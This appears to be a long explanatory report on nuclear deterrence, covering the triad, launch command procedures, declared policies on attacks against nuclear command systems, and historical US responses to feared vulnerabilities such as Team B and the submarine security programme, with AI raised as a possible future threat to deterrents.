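# AI and the nuclear deterrent: why governments treat a threat to it as their most serious alarm

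## What are the nuclear triad and second-strike capability?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Some of them divide their forces among land-based missiles, missile-carrying submarines and bombers, an arrangement called the nuclear triad. A state's deterrent consists of its nuclear forces and the command system needed to use them. Governments now ask whether artificial intelligence could weaken a deterrent, for instance by finding hidden missiles or disrupting the networks that carry launch orders.

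A nuclear deterrent has to survive a first strike, because an attacker need only worry about the weapons that would still work afterwards. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Lalwani argued that so long as two rivals both have this capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Strategists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

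A formula in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* helps to show why survival counts for more than numbers. Planners estimate the chance that a weapon reaches its target by multiplying three probabilities:

probability of arrival = reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy strike before it is launched. Suppose two states have missiles that never fail and enemies with no defences. The first has 1,000 warheads in places the enemy knows, and only 2 per cent would survive an attack, so it could land 20. The second has just 100 warheads, but half are out of the enemy's reach, so it could land 50 and has the stronger deterrent.

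A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces and command rather than its cities. The department lists missile silos, bomber bases, submarine bases and command centres as typical targets. A disarming first strike, which some writers call a "splendid" first strike, is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate at all.

### The legs of the triad

Each leg of the triad survives by a different method, and each has its own weakness.

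Land-based intercontinental missiles in silos rely on hardening to survive an attack. A silo is an underground shaft of reinforced concrete, and an attacker needs an accurate hit to destroy the missile inside. The United States has 400 such missiles, each carrying one warhead, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An attacker who aimed two warheads at every silo, to allow for failures, would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. That is about half of what Russia has loaded on its ballistic missiles. Silo missiles can also be launched quickly once the order comes. But they cannot move, commercial satellites can photograph them, and no one can call them back after launch.

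Russia and China put part of their land-based force on mobile launchers, large vehicles that each carry and fire a missile. A launcher is far easier to destroy than a silo, so its survival depends on the enemy not knowing where it is at the moment of attack. Crews move the launchers and hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels. The United States has no mobile launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their towns.

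Missile submarines, nuclear-powered boats armed with nuclear ballistic missiles, depend on staying hidden. Winter-Levy explained why they are so hard to find. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, which leaves sound as the main means of detection, and modern boats make very little noise compared with the ocean around them. Submarines are so hard to detect that some have collided underwater. Each American boat carries 80 to 100 warheads, based on Kristensen and Korda's figures of 20 missiles with four or five warheads each.

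Staying submerged hides a missile submarine but also blocks most radio signals to it. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command by a former Pentagon space adviser, Hays (2026) considers this the submarine's persistent difficulty in combat. Submarines in port are not hidden, and some are always in port. Of the 14 American missile submarines, about two are in long-term maintenance and one or two more are usually undergoing other work.

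Given warning, bombers can survive an attack by taking off and scattering. They are also the only leg of the triad that a leader can recall after sending it, so they can serve as a signal. But they are vulnerable on the ground. Russia keeps its deployed bomber weapons at two bases, and Kristensen and Korda report that losses in 2025 have left considerable uncertainty about how many of its bombers can operate. Bombers that take off still need hours to come within range of their targets and must get past air defences.

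An enemy trying to disarm a state with all three legs must therefore solve three unrelated problems at once. It must destroy the silos, find every submarine at sea and hit the bombers before they take off.

Not every nuclear state buys this insurance. Britain relies on submarines alone. It has four, keeps one at sea at all times, and arms that boat with about 40 warheads. Those 40 are what Britain could count on after a surprise attack on its bases, even one by Russia, whose usable stockpile is nearly twenty times the size of Britain's. The arrangement is cheap by nuclear standards, and it stakes everything on one boat staying hidden. (In 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 American aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, for use from the early 2030s within NATO.)

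Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how differently the larger powers have spread their forces:

| State | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed | Intercontinental land-based launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | about 475, silo and mobile | 6 | 20 |
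| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in storage and would need preparation. The gap between deployed and total warheads is widest for China, which has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, though this is changing. American officials have said in private that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may now carry nuclear weapons. The Pentagon judges that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, but no public evidence shows that those missiles have warheads. China already has more intercontinental launchers than either Russia or the United States, but only about a seventh as many warheads as Russia.

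All these numbers are estimates because the true figures are closely held secrets, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) caution in their world count for the Federation of American Scientists. Official data have also become scarcer since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired without a replacement. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, 200 more than Kristensen and Korda's figure.

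### How a launch order travels

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, command posts, communications links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone has over 100 separate NC3 systems. Some of the hardware also serves conventional military operations. For example, the satellites that would carry a nuclear order mostly carry conventional traffic. This sharing, known as entanglement, is dangerous because an enemy who attacks a satellite to win a conventional battle also threatens the nuclear force.

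A missile's flight time limits how much warning a country gets. Hays puts the warning at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for missiles fired from a submarine or from within the region. If the president wants to respond before the first warhead lands, every step after the warning has to fit into that time.

Warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines shortly after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself later in its flight. The United States has not published how long its own detection takes, but the Pentagon has described China's newer system in a report that Kristensen and Korda cite. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. If American sensors are about as quick, about 11 to 27 minutes remain.

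In the next stage, assessment, staff combine the sensor readings with intelligence, and the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, judges whether North America is really under attack. The Department of Defense wants two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, to report the same event, because a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. This check takes time, since the radar cannot confirm the satellite's report until the missile comes into its view.

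Officers then hold a conference call to assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, they hold a second call with the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. Advisers brief the president on the situation and the options. Staff prepared many of these options long before, because there would be no time to write new plans, though Strategic Command can adapt them to the crisis.

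Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a briefcase with the war plans and secure communications equipment. The president confirms their identity by reading codes from a card called the "biscuit", a procedure that verifies that the order is genuine but does not assess whether it is wise.

The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmits it over several routes at once. The message reaches silos and bombers by satellite and ordinary radio. For submarines, E-6B aircraft trail long antennas and broadcast at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater, so the submarines can receive the order without surfacing.

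The crews, who are last in the chain, compare the message with codes they already hold under seal, and two people must confirm the order and carry it out together. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock that must receive the right code before the weapon will arm. These steps serve what the military calls the always/never rule, under which a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its forces and command for ways that weapons could be used by mistake, without authority or through interference.

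The president may also choose to wait. This gives more time to decide, but the command system then has to survive the attack. The United States therefore keeps an airborne command post, the E-4B, ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can launch silo missiles if the underground control centres are destroyed.

### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Lalwani divides the possible attacks on a second strike into three: destroy the weapons, cut the command links, or intercept what the victim launches.

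A disarming first strike is difficult because it must destroy virtually all of the enemy's weapons. Winter-Levy notes that if even one submarine escapes, its warheads are probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the arsenal. Not all strategists accept so strict a standard. Some defend damage limitation, which aims to destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce the retaliation without expecting to prevent it.

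If an attacker cuts the command links, the missiles survive but their crews receive no orders. The attacker might kill the leadership, bomb the command posts, jam the radios or corrupt the computers. Some nuclear powers have warned that they might answer such acts with nuclear weapons. The planners' formula omits this danger because it assumes that somebody gives the order. In principle, this kind of attack is efficient, because one success would keep many weapons from being fired. States therefore prepare for a loss of contact with their forces. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the submarine captains, with instructions in case all communication with home is lost. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

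Interception lowers the last term of the formula, the chance of getting through defences. A missile shield that could not stop a full Russian attack might stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike. A state can therefore see its enemy's defences as a threat, even though they destroy nothing on the ground, because it suspects they are meant to intercept whatever survives a first strike.

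Launch on warning addresses the first two of these threats. The state fires when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any has landed. The attacker's warheads then fall on empty silos, and the launch order goes out while the leaders are alive and the communication links still work. The policy helps against interception only by sending more missiles at the defenses than the state could launch after absorbing an attack. It doesn't help if the enemy has secretly disabled the sensors or links beforehand, because launching on warning depends on them more than waiting does. Its greater drawback is that a president has only minutes to decide whether a sensor report is true, whereas waiting for the warheads to land would confirm the attack.

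The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning, fire after the first detonations or wait until the attack was over. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. Since 2022, the Pentagon has described a Chinese strategy of "early warning counterstrike", and Gebara (2026), in testimony to Congress, presented the shift as a source of new options for nuclear coercion. Kristensen and Korda write that China seems to be trying to strengthen its second strike by pairing ready missiles with early warning. Both readings can be right, but the second explains why China would accept the risk of a false alarm. Its silos are in fixed, well-photographed places, so missiles still in them when an attack lands may be destroyed before they can be launched.

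## Why do governments rank a threat to their deterrent above other dangers?

The US government sets out its nuclear policy every few years in a nuclear posture review. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) says there is "no higher priority for national defense" than replacing the nuclear triad. It also warns that a technical breakthrough that left the forces or their command highly vulnerable would dramatically change what weapons and policies the country needed. A document that asks Congress for money is bound to call its subject important, so this wording alone is weak support for ranking threats to the deterrent above other dangers. The ranking usually rests on five reasons, some much better than others.

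### Five reasons for the ranking

A state that loses its deterrent may be unable to rebuild it in time. In 2018 the Department of Defense expected the first of its new missile submarines to enter service in 2031. It warned that the fleet would shrink to ten available boats during the 2030s, while old boats retired and shipyards finished new ones. It admitted that repeated delays had used up all the slack between retiring old nuclear systems and fielding their successors. If a rival learned to track submarines next year, the United States could not field a better submarine for a long time.

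Quicker remedies include putting bombers back on alert, a daily practice until 1992, and dispersing them. Crews can also load extra warheads onto some silo missiles, but this is a poor remedy if the missiles are easy to hit, because a missile with several warheads is a better target than a missile with one. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), keeping a single warhead on each silo missile reduces an enemy's incentive to strike first.

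How hard it is to repair the command system depends on the damage. Engineers can sometimes patch a known software flaw in days, but satellites are harder to replace, and there are few of them. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that once older systems retire, the United States will rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. He also cites an American general who acknowledged in 2014 that losing one warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all possible launches.

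Other military plans also depend on the deterrent. David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2017 that it "underwrites all courses of diplomacy and every military operation". A president who sends troops to defend an ally against Russia has to expect that Russia will not respond by destroying American cities. In 2022 the Department of Defense argued that without confidence that they could deter nuclear escalation, leaders would find it harder and far more dangerous to commit conventional forces. Most American allies also go without nuclear weapons partly because they count on American ones. If they came to doubt the American deterrent, some might build their own.

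This second reason applies mainly to the United States. China has no comparable network of allies under its nuclear protection, yet it has spent heavily on making its forces harder to destroy. Allies also tend to ask whether an American president would risk an American city for one of theirs, and a safe submarine fleet would not settle that question. The department is also trying to reduce the dependence a little. Its 2022 plans call for conventional forces that can keep fighting after limited nuclear attacks.

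Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so a rival who wrongly thinks a deterrent is weak can be as dangerous as one who is right. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense judged that Russia expected to gain an advantage from using a few small nuclear weapons first. The Department considered this belief mistaken and called correcting it a "strategic imperative". It announced a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles, partly to remove any impression of a gap in American options.

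That case concerned what the United States could do in a limited war, not whether its forces could survive an attack. A leader would need much more confidence to order a disarming first strike, because the country's survival would depend on being right. A suspicion that the enemy's submarines have become easier to find would not be enough, but it might lead the same leader to push harder in a crisis. If the suspicion was wrong, the threatened government would have trouble correcting it, because proof that its submarines are still hidden could help a rival find them.

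Another reason is that a missile attack allows half an hour or less to respond, which is too little time to repair a radar or rethink a war plan. Officials therefore have to find and fix weaknesses beforehand. The US Department of Defense, however, played down this time pressure in 2022. It wrote that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, because its forces can withstand a first strike, and that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation.

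This is a government's account of its own safety, and it assumes that the sensors and submarines work as intended, which a serious threat to the deterrent would put in doubt. The account is still a useful correction. Minutes matter once missiles are in the air, but a claim that a rival's AI could now locate mobile launchers would probably reach officials in an intelligence report, and outside a crisis they would have weeks or months to examine it.

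The remaining reason is the cost of being wrong. Acton reckons that a nuclear war might kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people. Suppose officials see one chance in a thousand that a rival can disarm their country and will try to, and suppose the attack would kill 100 million. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the deaths:

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000

In an invented example, a disaster with an even chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected loss of 5,000 lives. A far less likely danger with an expected loss of 100,000 lives deserves twenty times as much concern.

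The same arithmetic applies to overreaction. Suppose the officials respond by raising alert levels and letting more commanders order a launch. If those steps remove the original danger completely but add one chance in a thousand of an accidental war on the same scale, the country is no safer. The two halves of the always/never rule conflict in this way. High stakes therefore justify investigating evidence that would be far too weak to act on.

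The main reasons for ranking a threat to the deterrent above other dangers are that a damaged deterrent is slow to repair and that an error could do great harm. Both apply to every nuclear state, whatever its alliances. The short warning time supports the ranking less than one might expect.

### What governments have declared

Some nuclear states have warned about attacks on their command systems, though their warnings differ in wording and scope. In 2018 the Department of Defense wrote that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include non-nuclear attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command systems, or the sensors that warn of an attack and assess it. Acton knew of no earlier American statement that made this threat explicitly.

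The other examples in the passage are attacks on civilian populations and infrastructure, so an attack on a radar, even one that kills nobody, appears in the same list as an attack on a city. The comparison makes more sense given the U.S. Department of Defense's view, stated in its handbook, that a deterrent is only as effective as its command network. If that is right, wrecking the network is a way of disarming the country.

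The Biden administration dropped the list in 2022. Its declaratory policy, the public statement of when it might use nuclear weapons, did not mention command or warning systems. The Department of Defense described a "very high bar" for nuclear use and a "narrow range" of situations in which nuclear weapons might still deter other attacks with strategic effect. Bugos (2022), in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies*, saw this as largely a return to the narrower policy of the Obama years.

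It is less clear how much changed in practice. Officials considered and rejected both a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and a "sole purpose" policy, under which the weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. They did so because rivals were fielding non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. An attack that blinded the United States to incoming missiles would very likely fall within the "narrow range", but the 2022 text included no explicit warning about such an attack.

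American policy since then is unclear. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan another formal review and that the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed a separate study of nuclear strategy and confirmed that declaratory policy would stay unchanged (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). Colby's praise suggests that the 2018 sentence about command is in force again, but "unchanged" could also refer to the 2022 wording, the most recent in a formal review.

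Russia's position has been steadier. Vladimir Putin approved the *Basic Principles of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* in June 2020 and replaced them with a new version in November 2024. The 2020 version gave four conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One was an enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. The Russian term for "action" is broad enough to cover a cyber attack as well as a missile strike.

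Putin kept that condition in 2024 and loosened others. The 2020 text allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the existence of the state. The 2024 text allows one if the attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Putin also added a fifth condition, reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have launched in large numbers and are crossing the border.

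The Russian condition on command depends on an attack's consequences, whereas the American sentence of 2018 depends on its target. If an enemy disabled one warning satellite and Russia could still retaliate without it, the attack would hardly meet the Russian condition. An equivalent attack on an American satellite would fit the 2018 wording, though an American president would still have to decide whether the circumstances were extreme.

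China makes no such threat. Its 2019 defence white paper, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), promises "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear reply even if conventional missiles destroyed Chinese launchers and command posts. American planners may doubt that China would keep the promise after such an attack. China may be just as worried about its deterrent as states that make the threat, but it has put its effort into silos, submarines and early warning instead.

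Under its 2021 Integrated Review, a statement of defence and foreign policy, Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. It deliberately leaves open when, how and on what scale it would use them. The review does not single out attacks on nuclear command. Britain also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but may reconsider if emerging technologies come to have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

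### Would a rival believe the American threat?

Acton welcomed the 2018 plan to modernize the command system but objected to the accompanying threat to answer non-nuclear attacks on it with nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear Russian or Chinese strike on American satellites would almost certainly kill no one, but a nuclear reply could start a war that killed millions of Americans. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing might reasonably conclude that no president would take that risk, and attack anyway. The president would then have to either back down, which would cast doubt on other American nuclear threats, or carry out a threat that made no sense.

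Acton's argument depends on the attacker having a motive other than nuclear war. Entanglement creates one, because American warning satellites also cue the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. An enemy losing a conventional war might attack the satellites to get its missiles through. Acton concedes that the threat would have some logic if the satellites served only nuclear forces, because an enemy would then have no reason to attack them except to prepare a nuclear strike.

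American officials defend ambiguity more than they defend this particular threat. In 2018 the Department of Defense wanted to keep rivals uncertain about exactly what might lead to a nuclear response, partly because non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage were improving and spreading. In 2022 the department wrote that its nuclear posture should also complicate an adversary's decisions about attacks with such weapons.

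A threat can deter without being likely to be carried out. An enemy who sees a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear reply would still be risking catastrophe to destroy some satellites. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review says only that extreme circumstances "could include" these attacks, so a president could hold back without breaking a promise. The victim also cannot easily tell whether the attacker is trying to win a conventional battle or preparing for a nuclear one, because a government that has just lost its view of enemy missile fields is equally blind in either case.

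But these points explain why governments fear such attacks better than they justify nuclear retaliation. A nuclear strike would not restore the lost satellite, and a government unsure of the attacker's purpose would have good reason to wait for more evidence, at least while its submarines were safe. Acton's objection is convincing when only one or two satellites are lost. The threat of nuclear retaliation is more believable if an enemy attacks many links at once and the victim is about to lose its ability to retaliate, which is close to the situation in the Russian text.

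Acton would rather make the attack less useful. He proposes placing 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that serve other purposes, as the United States did with a nuclear communications system during the Cold War. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to disable many of them to leave the country without warning of an attack. He is more doubtful about building separate nuclear and conventional systems, which would be expensive. Some missiles can also carry either kind of warhead, so a sensor meant only for nuclear attacks could not distinguish the missiles it should ignore.

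### The ranking in American law

As the Department of Defense noted in 2018, Congress directed the United States in the defence authorization act for 2017 to "afford the highest priority" to modernizing the nuclear triad, along with aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional bombs and the related command systems.

In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The panel could not be confident that critical military computer systems would work under attack from the most capable states. Its first recommendation was to protect the nuclear deterrent. It wanted Strategic Command to ensure that nuclear command and all three legs of the triad would still function during such an attack. The panel saw nuclear weapons as the last response to a cyber attack that threatened the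 country's existence, so they had to work even when other systems had failed.

In December 2017 Congress required the commanders of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the nuclear command and control system together at least once a year (*Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*, section 499 of title 10 of the U.S. Code). They must judge whether it could "operate through a cyber attack" by Russia, China or any other country or group they identify. To meet that standard, the system has to keep working after an intruder gets in, so keeping most intruders out is not enough.

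The first assessment evidently found things to fix. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress gave the secretary of defence from January to October 2021 to submit a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out its recommendations. Lawmakers preferred to hear about too many incidents than to miss one, and the Code now defines an "anomaly" in the nuclear command system so broadly that a suspicious incident can count even if it is only a potential threat to national security. The requirement for annual assessments lapses at the end of 2032 unless Congress renews it.

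Concern extends beyond cyber attack. The defence act for 2022 called for an independent examination of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command and the warning system, in effect a fail-safe review. Under the act for 2026, the Nuclear Weapons Council must also develop options for adjusting the deterrent as international conditions change, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The council consists of five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the agency that makes American warheads. An official who believed that AI had exposed a weakness in American nuclear forces would therefore have somewhere to report it.

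### High rank does not mean constant attention

The state of the command system is the best evidence that officials can rank something first and still neglect it. In 2018 the Department of Defense admitted that the system had last been comprehensively updated almost three decades earlier. Responsibility for running it was spread across the department. Acton called the system chronically underfunded.

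Spending doesn't closely match the priority governments give the deterrent either. The department expected nuclear forces to take at most about 6.4 per cent of its budget at the peak of the replacement programme, compared with 10.6 per cent in 1984 and 17.1 per cent in 1962. Submarines and missiles may cost less than a large army and navy, so a low share doesn't prove that officials care less about the deterrent than they claim. Budgets are also a poor guide to what a government would do if it thought the deterrent was failing.

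Recent strategy documents give a similarly mixed picture. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 names the defence of the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere as the top priority, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the strategy as relatively light on nuclear detail, though it includes a vow that the United States will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". Two months later Colby told senators that nuclear forces were "at the top of our priority list", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. These statements are compatible, because defending the homeland depends on the deterrent, but a phrase like "top priority"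 reveals little about how officials spend their time.

Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, though some nuclear work continued, including the use of AI to defend nuclear command against cyber attack.

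Their judgement concerns the Pentagon's adoption of AI in its own nuclear operations. It does not show how officials would respond to evidence that an enemy's AI could find American submarines or break into the command network. A department that does not want untested software near a launch order could, for that reason, both adopt AI slowly and respond urgently to such evidence.

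## What have governments done when they thought a deterrent was at risk?

A government that suspects its deterrent is failing can investigate, buy new weapons, prepare to launch sooner, or wait. Washington and Moscow have done all four since the 1970s. In five episodes, enough is public to compare what officials feared with what was true. Most of the detail comes from the United States, which has declassified far more than Russia has.

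### Team B and the detector nobody had seen

In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies wrote a regular joint estimate of Soviet strategic forces for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat. In August 1975, its chairman proposed a rival analysis of the same secret data. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

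The experiment had three outside groups. Two dealt with technical questions, and the third, on Soviet objectives, is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members had at most twelve weeks. Their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since released, acknowledges that the organizers deliberately picked people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held.

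One chapter dealt with submarines. Since 1971 the agencies had judged that the Soviet navy could not find enough American missile submarines in the open ocean to matter, and in 1975 they saw little potential for it to succeed within ten years. Yet in the same estimates they described a large and vigorous Soviet research effort and admitted that American knowledge of it was poor. The Soviet Union was behind in sonar, so it had invested heavily in other methods, such as searching for the disturbed water behind a submarine or for its effect on the Earth's magnetic field. American scientists had done much less work on these methods.

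Team B wrote that, given that spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such systems without American analysts recognizing them.

This inference runs backwards. Suppose analysts had put the chance of a deployed system at 10 per cent, and suppose American intelligence would miss such a system 70 per cent of the time. After they look and find nothing, the chance becomes

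(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.07

If a system is easy to hide, failing to see it leaves the probability that it exists almost unchanged, but cannot raise that probability. The heavy spending was a reason for suspicion, and the agencies had already reported the spending.

Team B also made better arguments. The agencies normally hedged their forecasts, so it was unusual for them to make an unqualified ten-year forecast, especially about research they admitted they did not understand. Team B wondered whether the agencies wanted to protect the American submarine programme. It concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero and that scientists of "indisputable neutrality" should review the evidence, much of which the Navy had not shared. The request was sensible, though Team B's own members had been chosen for their opinions.

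The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the experiment two years later and declined to rule on whose estimates were right. It approved of outside review in principle and found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively, but it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the Pipes group's findings. The agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart wrote in a separate statement that the exercise was little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

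Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and with exposing habits that persist today, such as assuming that an enemy thinks like an American. The Senate committee thought the team had less influence, and rejected a press claim that it had turned the 1976 estimate around "180 degrees".

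Team B turned out to be partly right about submarines. The Soviet navy fitted attack submarines with SOKS, a device for detecting wakes, according to a declassified intelligence report described by the nautical blog GeoGarage (2017). *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), an article on the electronics hobbyist site Hackaday, adds that a Soviet submarine once followed an American missile submarine for six days. Neither is a strong source. Even if both accounts are correct, tracking a fleet is much harder than following one submarine for six days, and a submarine has to find a wake before it can follow it. No public evidence shows that the Soviet Union could ever locate enough American submarines for a disarming first strike.

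### The Navy's attempts to find its own submarines

The Navy had been doing something close to what Team B wanted for years. In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, proposed a separate budget for keeping missile submarines safe from detection. The Navy already employed people to hunt Soviet submarines, and the physics was similar, but Foster wanted different staff. He feared that people working on both problems would drift towards one at the expense of the other, and he hoped that competition would improve both. (Foster later sat on the advisory board's committee that found fault with the intelligence estimates, so the same man had a hand in both responses.)

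The Navy gave the technical work to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. *APL's Submarine Security Program*, an account by Holmboe and Seymour, two of its managers, dates the laboratory's team to 1969 and the programme's official start to 1971. The team had instructions to leave "no stone unturned" and to pay little regard to cost. Most importantly, the researchers were to ask what the laws of physics permitted, not what spies had seen the Soviet Union build. This avoided the argument over why nobody had seen a Soviet detector, because any method that could work was worth testing whether or not the Soviets had thought of it.

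The laboratory followed roughly the same steps for each possible method of detection. Its staff estimated how strong a signal a submarine would give off and how much natural noise would hide it. They listed the unknowns, built models and instruments to investigate them, and usually tested these at sea against real submarines. If the method failed, they wrote it up and stopped. If it looked feasible, the Navy could change its submarines' tactics, alter their equipment, collect more intelligence or develop a countermeasure. The staff also returned to old ideas as technology changed, because newer computers might be able to pick out signals that had been too faint to detect.

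This took the laboratory well beyond sonar. In 1974 its researchers used a patrol aircraft to measure magnetic fields at sea, and they were the first to tow a superconducting magnetic sensor. In 1976 they fitted a submarine with probes to study the water of the Sargasso Sea. They also reviewed real patrols to see whether crews followed the tactics meant to keep them hidden. Holmboe and Seymour quote an admiral from those years as saying that "any theory is a threat" in the absence of understanding.

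Insiders wrote most of the public record. Rozmus, who wrote *SSBN Security*, was a founding participant in the programme, and McHugh, a Navy captain, noted that the results and even the topics of most of the studies remained highly classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that the boats stayed secure. The programme did lead the Navy to start a second one in 1985, to build countermeasures to the problems the first had uncovered. The laboratory also extended the work to attack submarines. Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program* describes the same approach today, in which researchers check physical models in full-scale tests at sea.

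### The "window of vulnerability"

Team B and the intelligence agencies agreed that America's land-based missiles were in growing danger. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies warned that Soviet missiles could "pose a major threat" to Minuteman, the main American silo missile, by the early 1980s. Team B thought even this warning understated the danger.

The United States had 1,054 missiles in silos. The Soviet Union deployed 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, each of which could carry ten warheads. That was enough to aim two warheads at every American silo and have more than 900 left over. American submarine missiles of the time were not accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, so a president who had lost the silos could retaliate mainly against cities, and would expect to lose American cities in return. Pessimists feared that the president would give in instead. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon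 official and Team B adviser, did much to popularize this argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reported that Henry Kissinger also backed it, but that no Soviet authority supported the idea.

Everything depended on accuracy. Engineers measure it by circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, a standard approximation gives

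chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

In an invented case, the lethal radius R is 300 metres and the attacker fires two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos. About 44 silos survive if the CEP is 200 metres, and about 460 survive if it is 400 metres. Here, misjudging the CEP by a factor of two changes the estimated number of surviving silos about tenfold.

The United States responded by developing a new ten-warhead missile, the MX, and argued for years over where to put it. President Carter planned to shuttle 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that an attacker would not know which shelters were occupied. President Reagan dropped that plan in 1981, and Congress then refused to pay for his alternative, which packed the silos close together. In January 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to find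 a solution.

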